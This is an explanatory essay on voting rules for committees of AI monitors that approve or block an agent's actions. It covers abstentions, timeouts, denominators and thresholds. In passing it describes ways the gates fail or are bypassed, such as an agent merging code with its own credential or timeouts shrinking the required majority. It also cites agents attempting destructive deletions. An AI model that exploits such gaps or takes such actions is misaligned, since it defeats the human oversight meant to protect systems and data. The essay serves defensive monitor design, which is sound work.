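# Voting rules for committees of AI monitors, with abstention and non-response

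## What a committee of AI monitors decides and how votes go missing

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things like run commands, edit files, send messages or move money. It often takes many steps without anyone watching each one, and some of those steps do irreversible damage. One safeguard is to have a monitor judge an action before it runs. A monitor can be a language model, a rule-based checker or a person. A committee is a group of monitors that judge the same action, together with a voting rule that combines their answers into one decision on whether to run or block it.

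The gateway is the component that collects the answers, applies the rule, and runs or blocks the action. The vote matters only if the gateway controls execution. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, contrasts an effective gate with an advisory review, which can record a rejection and still leave the agent a way to go ahead. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that holds its own credential for merging code, and so can call the merge interface directly and bypass the person who was supposed to approve the merge.

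Gateways with a single monitor already exist. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes one that intercepts a coding agent's requests to the operating system. A language model judges the requests that a preset profile does not cover, and a denied request never takes effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this reviewer stopped an agent at the company from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster) and deleting training jobs in progress.

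*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes a working committee of language models that review an agent's work, in one case before the agent submits a simulation. Each critic votes Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. A single Malicious vote fails the work, and a single Reject sends it back for revision. The critics have no label for "I cannot tell".

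### One decision, from proposal to deadline

Suppose an agent is asked to free up storage space. It finds a database, mistakes it for an old copy, and proposes to delete it. The database is live and has no backup.

The gateway holds the command, starts a timer, and sends the command to seven monitors with the agent's instructions and a record of what it has done so far. Each monitor can return approve, block, "cannot assess", or nothing usable. At the deadline, the gateway counts the responses it has received and acts on them. Some systems set no deadline. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), execution pauses before a sensitive tool call and resumes only after explicit approval, unless the operator has configured automatic approval. That suits a single reviewer when the agent can wait, but with seven monitors, one broken connection could hold up the whole process.

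The seven-monitor committee has five language models, one rule-based checker and one human reviewer.

| Monitor | What it is | Its judgment, given enough time | What the gateway has at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | language model | approve | approve |
| 2 | language model | approve | approve |
| 3 | language model | block | block |
| 4 | language model | block | nothing |
| 5 | language model | block | nothing |
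| 6 | rule-based checker | approve | approve |
| 7 | human reviewer | block | block |

If all seven monitors answered in time, they would vote four to three to block the command, and the database would survive. But time runs out while monitors 4 and 5, which would both vote to block, are still searching the company's code for programs that use the database. The gateway counts only the five votes cast, which are three to two for running the command, and deletes the database. No monitor changed its judgment, and the gateway read all five answers correctly.

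The outcome depends on whose votes are missing. If only one of the four blockers had timed out, the vote would have been tied three to three. If two approvers had timed out instead, the vote would have been four to one for blocking, and nobody would have noticed a problem.

A missing vote can also make blocking more likely. The simulation committee has two critics and asks for a revision if more than half of the votes are Concern. One Concern out of two is not more than half, so the work goes through. If the other critic's call failed and the program divided by the number of votes it received, that Concern would be one out of one, and the work would go back for revision.

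### The two errors, and safe and live rules

The committee can make two kinds of error. It makes an unsafe approval when it allows a harmful action, such as the deletion above, and a false block when it stops a harmless one.

Tests often measure only one of these. For a coding study, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, while auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands. The gap is large even allowing for Anthropic testing its own product. The experiment did not measure false blocks, because every test command was dangerous and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

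A voting rule is safe if it runs no harmful action, and live if it blocks no harmless one, in each case under stated assumptions about failures. Without such assumptions, a rule can guarantee safety only by blocking every action, and liveness only by running every action.

Suppose the seven monitors decide by simple majority, all seven answer, and at most three judge wrongly. A harmful action then gets at most three approvals and at least four blocks, so it does not run. A harmless action gets at least four approvals, so it runs. Under these assumptions the majority rule is both safe and live. The deletion in the database case got through because two monitors failed to answer, which violates the assumptions. Exactly three monitors judged wrongly, which the assumptions allow.

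### How a vote goes missing, and what the gateway can tell

A monitor abstains when it answers but declines to say "approve" or "block". A non-response occurs when a monitor gives no usable answer by the deadline. "Missing vote" means either one where the difference does not matter. In the table, the first two rows are abstentions and the rest are non-responses.

| How the vote goes missing | What reaches the gateway | What the gateway can tell |
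|---|---|---|
| Stated abstention | "cannot assess", in the agreed format | That the monitor abstained; the reason only if the format asks for one |
| Recusal: the monitor should not judge this case, for instance because it wrote the code | A statement to that effect | A recusal, if the format has a separate code for it; otherwise an ordinary abstention |
| Refusal by a model | A stop code from the provider, or prose that declines the task | A refusal, if there is a code or the gateway knows the wording; otherwise unreadable output |
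| Unreadable output | Text that is cut short, empty or in the wrong format | That parsing failed, but not what the monitor judged |
| Timeout | Nothing by the deadline | Silence |
| Outage | A connection or server error, or nothing | An outage, if an error arrives; otherwise silence |
| Human reviewer does not reply | Nothing by the deadline | Silence, and perhaps whether the message was delivered |

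Abstentions are the easiest to recognise, if the answer format allows them. *Bounded Loops* (2026) lets its gate return PASS, REJECT or INCAPACITY, the last for when the gate could not form an opinion. An abstention can also come with useful information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician checking the decisions of a panel of models abstained on two of ten items, and one comment from the review was a request to see more of the patient's note. A gateway could act on such a request, which a timeout would not provide.

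A monitor may refuse to vote because its prompt contains attack code or stolen data, which safety training teaches models to decline. Refusals are harder to detect because providers signal them in different ways. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judge models react to rewording, warns that software which recognises only one model family's form of refusal will report none for the others. The benchmark also measures how often a judge answers one phrasing of a question but refuses another with the same meaning. A refusal may therefore depend as much on the prompt's wording as on the action under review.

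Output that a parser can't read often contains a usable verdict. In one experiment in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), all 612 requests to a locally run judge completed, but the strict parser rejected 211 of the answers because the model had wrapped them in code-formatting marks. It rejected 188 of 306 answers under one version of the judging criteria and 23 of 306 under another. A more lenient parser would have recovered many of them, but lenient parsing can also misread a verdict. For example, a gateway that searches loose text for "approve" will find it in "I cannot approve this".

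The gateway has the least information when a monitor sends no response. A server that is down may return an error at once, which the gateway can log as an outage. But a server that accepts the request and then hangs looks the same as a monitor that is still processing the request. A human reviewer who hasn't replied may likewise be asleep, or may be reading the agent's log and becoming alarmed.

Software can sort failures most reliably by whether a reply arrived. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) does this. Its program may resend a request once after a transport failure (a network error, timeout or server error), but not after a semantic failure (a refusal, truncated answer or unparseable text). *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) adds configuration failures, such as a missing credential or a wrong model name, which its program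 catches before the first decision. That check is worth copying for a committee, because a monitor with a bad credential misses every vote.

### How often it happens

Good figures on live gateways are scarce. Most of the evidence comes from studies that use language models to judge text or other agents' work.

The most careful count is in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which logs abstentions separately from failed calls. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judged the same 5,003 items. On 1,225 yes-or-no items, no model chose CANNOT_ASSESS, an option defined as one to use rarely. On the other 3,778, mostly graded scales with an option for "cannot assess / not applicable", the models abstained 12, 29 and 24 times, less than 1% each. Forty-five of those 65 abstentions were on one criterion, whether a chatbot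 recovers from its own errors. The question makes little sense for a chatbot that made none, and human raters answered N/A to it 23.2% of the time. Only nine calls failed, all of them empty responses from DeepSeek.

Approve-or-block is a yes-or-no question, so the first result suggests that monitors told to abstain only rarely may almost never abstain. This is only suggestive, because the two groups of items differed in subject and scale as well as in the wording of the option.

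Other studies lost more. The models in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) do the work closest to a monitor's, judging agents' tool calls, and about 3.3% of the main judge calls still had no verdict after two rounds of retries. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), two Gemini judges lost about 2% of their verdicts in three of the test conditions because the provider's rate limits outlasted the retries. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* reports a much lower failure rate, 0.06% for Luna on its main panel. Across all the paper's panels, Luna had eleven final failures, of which nine were refusals and two were truncated answers.

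Small rates of missing votes add up over a committee. If each of seven monitors misses 3.3% of its votes, independently of the others, at least one vote is missing in about 21% of decisions and two or more in about 2%. If each monitor instead misses 0.18%, the rate of DeepSeek's nine empty responses, at least one vote is missing in a little over 1% of decisions.

Failures also cluster, so the average failure rate can be low even when some trials lose many answers. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) ran panels of models that revise their estimates turn by turn. In one task, the average rate of failed answers was at most 3.18% in every included condition, but a single trial reached 37.87%. In another task, 23 of 135 trials produced no usable observations.

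A live gateway will probably lose more votes than these studies did, because most of them could retry without a deadline. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports response times for a production system that screens agents' interactions, with a target of 100 milliseconds. At 30 requests a second on one accelerator chip, between 1% and 10% of calls missed the target. If that target were a voting deadline, each late call would be a timeout.

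### Missing votes that look like votes

Even in careful work, a failed call can be counted as a verdict, which is harder to notice than a missing vote. Three of DeepSeek's nine empty responses were on yes-or-no items, where the test software recorded each failed request as UNMET. Rao and Callison-Burch report that their scoring used these verdicts without checking the failure logged beside each one. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports a related problem, in which some judges returned correctly formatted but empty answers. These pass a format check that a garbled reply would fail.

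The default can also be an approval. *CURA* (2026) tests a gate that decides, before an agent starts work on a computer, whether its task is feasible. On 14 tasks the gate used up its 20 turns and defaulted to "feasible", with no warning. In response, the paper treats the gate's delays and the length of its deliberation as signs of risk in themselves. If that is right, the monitors that run out of time are not a random sample, because they are more likely to be facing a hard case, as monitors 4 and 5 were.

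People also approve actions out of habit, without judging them, and the gateway logs these approvals as ordinary votes. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

The remedy for machine failures is mostly to record them separately from verdicts. In *AGM* (2026), a robot control system, a service fault returns a reserved value that cannot be mistaken for a verdict. The test software in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) logs a verifier query that exceeds 30 seconds as a verifier failure, never as a pass. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, Claude Code records "no verdict" when a review result never arrives, the program cannot read its format, or the check times out. It then denies the action, which is a fail-closed default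 (a fail-open default would not count the missing verdict against running the action). A seven-monitor gateway can similarly record each monitor's raw reply, its time of arrival, and a status that separates approve and block from every kind of missing vote the gateway can recognise. In the database case, the record would show three approvals, two blocks and two timeouts, and a voting rule could then take the timeouts into account.

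## Writing a rule that covers every kind of ballot

In the database case, the gateway counted three approvals against two blocks and deleted the database. Suppose its specification required "a majority of the monitors". When all seven monitors answer approve or block, the phrase is unambiguous, because approvals outnumber blocks exactly when there are at least four of them. When two monitors time out, the phrase could mean a majority of the votes cast, which three approvals satisfy, or a majority of all seven monitors, which requires four.

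Parliaments face the same problem when members abstain or stay away, and they have adopted several rules to handle it. *Majorities with a quorum* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2010) puts these rules into one model, which applies to monitors with almost no changes.

### Four ballots

In the model, a committee votes on a motion that either passes or fails, and each member casts one of four ballots: yes, no, abstain or absent. For a committee of monitors, "cannot assess" counts as an abstention and a non-response counts as an absence. "Approve" counts as a yes if the motion is to run the action and as a no if the motion is to block it.

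Y, N, A and H are the numbers of yes, no, abstaining and absent members (H is for "home"). They add up to n, the size of the committee. A voting rule specifies which combinations pass the motion, and the motion fails in all other cases. If every monitor's vote counts equally, only the four totals matter. Seven monitors can produce 120 sets of totals, and only eight of these have no abstentions or absences. A rule that covers only yes and no votes therefore leaves the other 112 cases for a programmer to decide, perhaps without noticing.

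Laruelle and Valenciano place few conditions on a voting rule. A motion passes if everyone votes yes, and fails if nobody does. A passing motion still passes if a member switches from no to abstain, from abstain to yes, or from absent to yes. Unlike earlier models, theirs has no condition comparing absence with a no vote or an abstention.

Felsenthal and Machover (2002), in *Models and reality*, pointed out that nearly all research on voting power left out abstention as a separate option, and that scholars had misdescribed the UN Security Council and the US legislature by leaving it out. Their ternary voting rules have three ballots, with abstention between yes and no. Laruelle and Valenciano's model reduces to these rules if nobody can be absent. Members of the Austrian parliament can vote yes, vote no or stay away, but cannot abstain. The Austrian rule therefore also has three ballots,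 but it doesn't fit the ternary model because absence does not always fall between yes and no.

Freixas and Zwicker (2009), in *Anonymous yes-no voting with abstention and multiple levels of approval*, allow any number of ballot options, provided that they run in order from most to least approval. That would suit monitors that grade an action from one to five. It does not suit a committee with a minimum turnout, where absence can hurt a motion more or less than a no vote, depending on the other ballots. In an example from Laruelle's *Dichotomous Collective Decision-Making*, the Belgian parliament has 150 members, and more than 75 must take part. A motion with 50 yes votes, 40 no votes and 60 absences passes. If 20 of the no voters stay away, only 70 members take part and the motion fails. If 20 of the absent members instead turn up and vote no, it fails by 60 to 50. Members can also vote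 strategically when there are four ballot options, which they cannot do when they can only vote yes or no (Artabe Echevarria, Laruelle and Valenciano Llovera, 2011, *Preferences, actions and voting rules*).

### Four majorities

Laruelle and Valenciano distinguish four kinds of majority. The table gives the formula for each and the weight of each ballot. To apply a rule, the gateway adds up the weights of all seven ballots and passes the motion if the total is above zero.

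| Majority | The motion passes if | Yes | No | Abstain | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Y > N | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Of those present | Y > ½(Y + N + A) | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Of those not abstaining | Y > ½(Y + N + H) | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Absolute | Y > ½(Y + N + A + H) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

For a majority of those present, the formula Y > (Y + N + A)/2 simplifies to Y > N + A. A yes therefore weighs 1, a no or an abstention weighs −1, and an absence weighs 0. The paper's weights are half as large, which doesn't change the result. If the motion needs more than a share q of the votes instead of half, a yes weighs 1 − q and each ballot that counts against the motion weighs −q. At two-thirds, each such ballot cancels two yes votes.

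The four rules differ only in whether an abstention counts against the motion and whether an absence does. Under a simple majority, neither does. Under a majority of those present, abstaining is the same as voting no. Under a majority of those not abstaining, being absent is the same as voting no. Under an absolute majority, abstaining and being absent are both the same as voting no.

A designer might describe "cannot assess" as a neutral answer in the monitors' instructions. That is accurate under simple majority and under a majority of those not abstaining. Under the other two rules, a monitor that gives this answer on a motion to run in effect votes to block.

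Parliaments use three of the four rules. In Laruelle and Valenciano's examples, the Swedish parliament decides by simple majority and the Finnish parliament by a majority of those present. Absolute majorities are mostly used for higher-stakes decisions. Spain requires one for its organic laws (a special class of legislation), Hungary to elect a prime minister, and Slovakia for a vote of no confidence. Denmark requires five-sixths of all members to delegate powers. A gateway could likewise apply a stricter rule to deleting a database than to renaming a file. Norway avoids the problem of counting abstentions and absences by convention, since every legislator should attend and must vote for or against. A designer can copy part of this by removing "cannot assess" from the answer format, but monitors may still time out.

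Laruelle and Valenciano knew of no parliament that uses a majority of those not abstaining. They argue for it on the grounds that members who abstain are probably indifferent, so the rest should decide. The rule also suits monitors because it distinguishes a monitor that looked at the action and could not tell from one that never answered. It also sets a minimum turnout, since the formula implies that Y + A > n/2. With seven monitors, at least four must vote yes or abstain, so an outage that silences four stops the action.

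### Seven monitors, four results

Suppose the gateway puts a motion to run to the seven monitors. Three vote yes, one votes no, one abstains and two time out.

- Simple majority: three against one. The total weight is +2 and the action runs.
- Majority of those present: three out of five. The total is +1 and the action runs.
- Majority of those not abstaining: three out of six. The total is 0, which is a tie, so the motion fails and the gateway blocks the action.
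- Absolute majority: three out of seven. The total is −1 and the gateway blocks the action.

Neither of the two middle rules is always stricter than the other. If two monitors had abstained and one had timed out, requiring a majority of those present would have blocked the action, with three votes in favor out of six, while requiring a majority of those not abstaining would have allowed it, with three out of five.

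In the database case (three to two, with two timeouts), a motion to run would pass under a simple majority or a majority of those present, and the database would be deleted. The motion would fail under the other two rules, leaving the database intact.

With seven monitors, the four rules can disagree only when at least two votes are missing. If just one is missing, the other six split evenly or one side leads by at least two, and a single missing vote cannot cancel a lead of two. Two or more missing votes are rare if monitors fail independently at the rate in *AgentJudgeBench*, so the choice among the four rules would seldom matter. It would matter more often if failures cluster or hard cases cause more timeouts, and those may be the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

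If one of seven monitors approves an action and the other six time out, the action runs under simple majority and under a majority of those present. If the other six answer "cannot assess" instead, it runs under simple majority and under a majority of those not abstaining. Only absolute majority blocks the action in both cases, but under that rule any four missing votes stop every action, including harmless ones.

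### Choosing the denominator

To pass, a motion needs votes from more than half of a certain number of members, called the denominator. *Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024), written at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists four possible denominators: the nominal size of the body, its size without vacant seats, the number of members present, and the number who did not abstain.

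Even with a list this careful, two engineers could correctly implement the same sentence and build gateways that disagree, because "did not abstain" can be read in two ways. Flater means members who voted yes or no, so only no votes count against the motion. Laruelle and Valenciano's majority of those not abstaining also includes absent members in the denominator. With the ballots above, Flater's version gives three out of four and the action runs, while Laruelle and Valenciano's gives three out of six and the gateway blocks it.

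Vacant seats cause a subtler problem. In a parliament, a seat is vacant if nobody holds it, and an absent member still holds a seat. Software can easily treat an absent monitor as a vacant seat, because many systems run a health check that removes unresponsive servers from the list of active ones. If the gateway takes its denominator from that list and two of seven monitors go down, the denominator falls to five, and three approvals count as an absolute majority. If the check removes every monitor that fails to answer, the gateway applies the formula for a majority of those present, Y > ½(n − H), even though the written rule still requires an absolute majority.

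A designer can prevent this by setting the list of monitors before the vote opens and not changing it until the vote closes. Permanently removing a broken monitor is then a separate decision, which somebody should make openly because it can lower the number of approvals an action needs.

### Motion to run or motion to block

Now suppose the gateway instead asks the monitors to vote on a motion to block the action. Their judgements stay the same, so the three that approve of the action vote no, the one that objects votes yes, one still abstains and two still time out.

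| Majority | Motion to run | Motion to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 to 1, passes: action runs | 1 to 3, fails: action runs |
| Of those present | 3 of 5, passes: action runs | 1 of 5, fails: action runs |
| Of those not abstaining | 3 of 6, fails: action blocked | 1 of 6, fails: action runs |
| Absolute | 3 of 7, fails: action blocked | 1 of 7, fails: action runs |

The motion to block fails under all four rules, so the action runs. The rules that made it hardest to approve the action also make it hardest to block. Whether an absolute majority rule is cautious therefore depends on whether the motion is to run the action or to block it.

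Under every rule here, the status quo stands unless the motion wins. If the motion is to run an action, the status quo is that the action does not happen, and if the motion is to block it, the status quo is that it goes ahead. A missing vote either has no effect or counts against the motion, so it can only help the status quo.

The wording changes the decision exactly when the gap between approvals and blocks is no larger than the number of missing votes that weigh −1 under the rule in use, because then neither motion can pass. In the example the gap is two. Three missing votes weigh −1 under absolute majority, and two do under a majority of those not abstaining, so the wording decides in both cases. Only one does under a majority of those present, and none do under simple majority, so the action runs with either wording.

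Under simple majority, then, the wording matters only in a tie, which happens in 20 of the 120 possible sets of totals. It matters in 60 sets under each of the middle rules and in 80 under absolute majority. These counts are not probabilities, since most decisions will have few missing votes. When all seven monitors vote yes or no, the wording never matters, so a designer who tests the gateway only with complete votes will not find the problem.

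If all seven monitors are silent, no monitor has voted yes and the motion fails. This follows from one of the model's basic conditions, so it holds for every rule the model allows. Whatever majority the rule requires, a total outage of the monitors blocks every action if the motion is to run the action, and lets every action run if the motion is to block it.

The log should not describe a failed motion to block as an approval. Flater's scheme distinguishes between acceptance, rejection, no sufficient majority either way, and no quorum. He also warns that rejecting every option on the ballot is not a consensus for the status quo. In the example under absolute majority, neither side has four votes, so the log can record "no majority either way" next to the gateway's action.

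A motion to run suits an action that nobody can undo, because the gateway then needs positive support before it acts. A motion to block may be reasonable where actions are easy to reverse and delays are disruptive, such as when an agent edits a draft with a full version history. The designer must choose between them deliberately, and not end up with a motion to block just because a function happened to be called `should_block`.

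### How the UN and the EU count silence

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent. Article 27 of the UN Charter (United Nations, *Vote and Majority Required*) requires nine affirmative votes for any non-procedural decision, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The nine-vote requirement stays the same however many members vote, so an abstention or absence has the same effect on it as a no.

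The words about permanent members are less clear, and could mean either that all five must vote yes or only that none may vote no. According to *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020), the future permanent members gave the impression at the founding conference that all five would have to vote yes. But in 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain, and the Council still adopted it. When Britain abstained on Indonesia in 1947, the Council's president ruled that the phrase covered only permanent members "who participate in the voting", and no member of the Council objected.

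The dispute came back in 1970, after the Council asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the court rejected the argument, citing the Council's long and consistent practice. It added that a permanent member that wants to stop a resolution only has to vote no.

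The court's reasoning covered voluntary abstention. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's early practice, treats absence as a separate question and notes that the voting records distinguish members who abstained, did not participate or were absent. The president's phrase from 1947 would seem to excuse all three. In 1973, the Council treated a resolution as adopted with ten yes votes, none of them from a permanent member. Four permanent members abstained and China did not participate.

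A permanent member's abstention thus neither counts toward the nine votes a resolution needs nor vetoes it. Rules with several conditions, like this one, still fit the four-ballot model. Laruelle and Valenciano proved in *Quaternary dichotomous voting rules* that any rule in their model is equivalent to a finite set of weighted totals that must all pass.

Giving the human reviewer a veto raises the same ambiguity as the Charter. "The action runs if a majority approves and the human agrees" could mean that the human must approve, or only that the human must not object. In the database case the human voted to block, so either version would have saved the database. If the human had been asleep, only the version that requires approval would have saved it. The Security Council had decades of practice and a court to settle the Charter's meaning, but a gateway will apply whichever meaning the programmer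 had in mind.

The EU treaties deal with abstention more explicitly, and its effect depends on which rule applies. Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, available on EUR-Lex, covers cases where only some member states take part in a policy and the Council of ministers is not acting on a proposal from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. A qualified majority then requires at least 72% of the Council members for the participating states, representing at least 65% of those states' population. The 72% is a share of all those members, whether or not they vote. With 25 participating states, a proposal needs 18 yes votes, so eight abstentions defeat it even if nobody votes against it.

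The same article provides that when the Council must act unanimously, abstentions by members "present in person or represented" do not prevent it from acting. A minister's abstention therefore counts against a proposal under qualified majority but does not block it under unanimity. The provision does not cover members who are neither present nor represented. A monitoring committee could make the same distinction, allowing an action to run if a monitor states that it abstains but not if it times out.

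### What a written rule must contain

A written rule has to specify the motion, the denominator, the treatment of ties and the effect of each kind of ballot. For the seven-monitor committee, a rule based on absolute majority could read as follows.

| Item | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Motion | "Run this action." If the motion fails, the gateway blocks the action. |
| Denominator | All seven monitors on the list when the vote opens. A monitor that goes down during the vote stays on the list. |
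| Tie rule | The motion passes only if the total weight is above zero. A total of exactly zero fails. |
| Effect of each ballot | Approve: +1. Block: −1. "Cannot assess": −1. No usable answer by the deadline, for any reason: −1. |

The denominator and the ballot effects must be consistent. A rule that requires a majority of all seven monitors but gives a timeout a weight of zero contradicts itself, and the code will implement only one of the two instructions. The tie rule is needed even though seven weights of plus or minus one can never add up to zero, because ties become possible if somebody changes the weight of "cannot assess" to zero or retires a monitor.

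The phrase "for any reason" covers refusals, unreadable output and errors that nobody has thought of yet. Without it, a new kind of failure would have no assigned weight, and many programs would skip it, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

Before the gateway goes live, a short program can print the gateway's decision for each of the 120 possible sets of totals. A reviewer can read the list in a few minutes and look for unintended results, such as an action that runs with one approval and six timeouts.

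## Setting the number of votes needed

When all seven monitors answer, the sample rule blocks an action if at least four of them vote to block it. A gateway could instead block on one or two votes, and the choice can change each error rate by a factor of more than a thousand. To isolate the effect of the threshold, this section assumes that every monitor answers in time and that their errors are independent, so one monitor's mistake on an action does not make another's more likely. The next section drops the independence assumption, which fails when monitors share a model or a source of evidence.

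### Error rates at each threshold

A flag is a vote to block. Suppose each of n monitors flags a harmful action with probability h and a harmless one with probability f, and the gateway blocks any action that gets at least k flags. An unsafe approval happens when a harmful action gets fewer than k flags, and a false block happens when a harmless action gets k or more. C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j monitors out of n.

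- Unsafe approvals: U(k) = Σ C(n, j) hʲ(1 − h)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1
- False blocks: B(k) = Σ C(n, j) fʲ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

Suppose each of the seven monitors flags 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. These rates are made up, though the first is not far from the 89% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier stopped in the study described earlier. With a threshold of two flags, a harmful action runs if no monitor flags it (0.2⁷ = 0.0000128) or if exactly one does (7 × 0.8 × 0.2⁶ = 0.000358), so about 0.037% of harmful actions run.

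| Flags needed to block (k) | Unsafe approvals, share of harmful actions | False blocks, share of harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013% | 30.2% |
| 2 | 0.037% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.47% | 0.38% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 0.019% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 0.0006% |
| 6 | 42.3% | 0.00001% |
| 7 | 79.0% | almost none |

A single monitor would approve 20% of unsafe actions and block 5% of harmless ones. Requiring two, three or four votes to block an action lowers both error rates. Requiring only one vote almost eliminates unsafe approvals, but it blocks nearly a third of harmless actions.

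Changing the threshold k reduces one type of error but increases the other, while adding monitors can reduce both. With three monitors and a threshold of two, the unsafe approval rate is 10.4% and the false block rate is 0.73%. With seven monitors and a threshold of three, those rates are 0.47% and 0.38%.

With all seven answering, a threshold of two flags is the same as requiring six approvals.

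### Choosing k from the rate and cost of harm

The table does not settle which k is best, because that also depends on how common harmful actions are and what each error costs. Let s be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, L the loss from an unsafe approval, and D the cost of a false block. The average cost per action is

s × L × U(k) + (1 − s) × D × B(k).

The easiest way to find the best k is to consider actions with exactly j flags. Blocking them is worthwhile if the harm prevented outweighs the harmless work stopped. This is true when R times the likelihood ratio is above 1. R = s/(1 − s) × L/D is the odds that an action is harmful, multiplied by the ratio of the loss from allowing a harmful action to the loss from blocking a harmless one. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often harmful actions get exactly j flags than harmless ones do. Here each flag contributes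 a factor of 0.80/0.05 = 16 and each approval a factor of 0.20/0.95, or 1/4.75. Changing one approval to a flag multiplies the ratio by 16 × 4.75 = 76.

| R | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.0016 to 0.12 | 4 flags |
| 0.12 to 9.4 | 3 flags |
| 9.4 to 718 | 2 flags |
| 718 to 54,600 | 1 flag |
| above 54,600 | block every such action without a vote |

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful and the agent proposes a million actions. The last three columns give the total loss for three values of L/D, counting each false block as one unit.

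| k | Unsafe approvals | False blocks | Cost if L/D = 1,000 | Cost if L/D = 100,000 | Cost if L/D = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 301,361 | 301,000 | 303,000 | **314,000** |
| 2 | 0.37 | 44,336 | 45,000 | **81,000** | 416,000 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 3,753 | **8,400** | 471,000 | 4,676,000 |
| 4 | 33 | 193 | 34,000 | 3,335,000 | 33,344,000 |

A threshold of four is best only when mistakes do little harm, for example when an unsafe approval is ten times as bad as a false block.

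The best threshold rises as harmful actions become rarer and falls as they become more severe. With L/D fixed at 100,000, it is one flag if one action in a hundred is harmful, two at one in a thousand, three at one in 100,000, and four at one in ten million. Because only the product of frequency and severity matters, a harm that is a hundred times rarer and a hundred times worse calls for the same threshold. Neither severity nor rarity alone is therefore enough to choose between a one-flag rule and a majority.

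Nobody will know R precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough, since each threshold stays optimal over a 76-fold range of R. The range is narrower when the monitors are less accurate. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, derived the best special majority from the same kinds of inputs: the prior bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group.

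With a threshold of two in the example, the gateway stops about 44 harmless actions for every harmful one, so a person reviewing the blocked actions would see mostly false alarms. The testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. D, the harm from a false block, should therefore include the reviewer's loss of attention as well as the delay.

### What Condorcet's jury theorem adds

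The best-known argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list its assumptions. Voters choose independently between two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, the group decides by simple majority, and before the vote the two alternatives are equally likely to be correct. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards one as the (odd) number of voters grows. If p is below one half, that probability falls towards zero, and if p equals one half, it remains one half. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 96.7% of the time with seven voters and more than 99% of the time with thirteen.

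A monitor has one accuracy on harmful actions and another on harmless ones, and averaging the two can be misleading. Suppose a monitor flags only 40% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, and one action in a thousand is harmful. Its overall accuracy is 98.9%, far above one half. But a majority of seven such monitors catches only 29% of harmful actions, fewer than one monitor alone, and adding more monitors lowers that percentage further.

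The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a version that avoids this problem by requiring each voter to be more likely right than wrong in each state of the world, for instance both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The 40% monitor does not meet that condition.

These weak monitors are still useful with a lower threshold. If two flags are enough to block an action, a committee of seven blocks 84% of harmful actions and only 0.2% of harmless ones. In a large committee, the share of monitors that flag an action is close to h if the action is harmful and close to f if it is harmless. Any threshold between h and f will therefore separate harmful from harmless actions almost perfectly, provided the monitors' errors are independent. A majority is a good threshold only when h is above one half and f is below it.

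### Weighting monitors of unequal accuracy

So far every flag has counted the same. If the monitors differ in accuracy, the same comparison of costs gives the best weights. For a particular pattern of votes, the gateway compares how probable that pattern is for a harmful action and for a harmless one. With independent errors, each probability is a product with one factor per monitor. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each vote adds a fixed amount:

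- a flag from monitor i adds ln(hᵢ/fᵢ)
- an approval from monitor i adds ln((1 − hᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ)), which is negative for any useful monitor

The gateway blocks the action if the total plus ln R is above zero. This rule minimizes expected loss because it picks the option with the lower expected loss for every pattern of votes.

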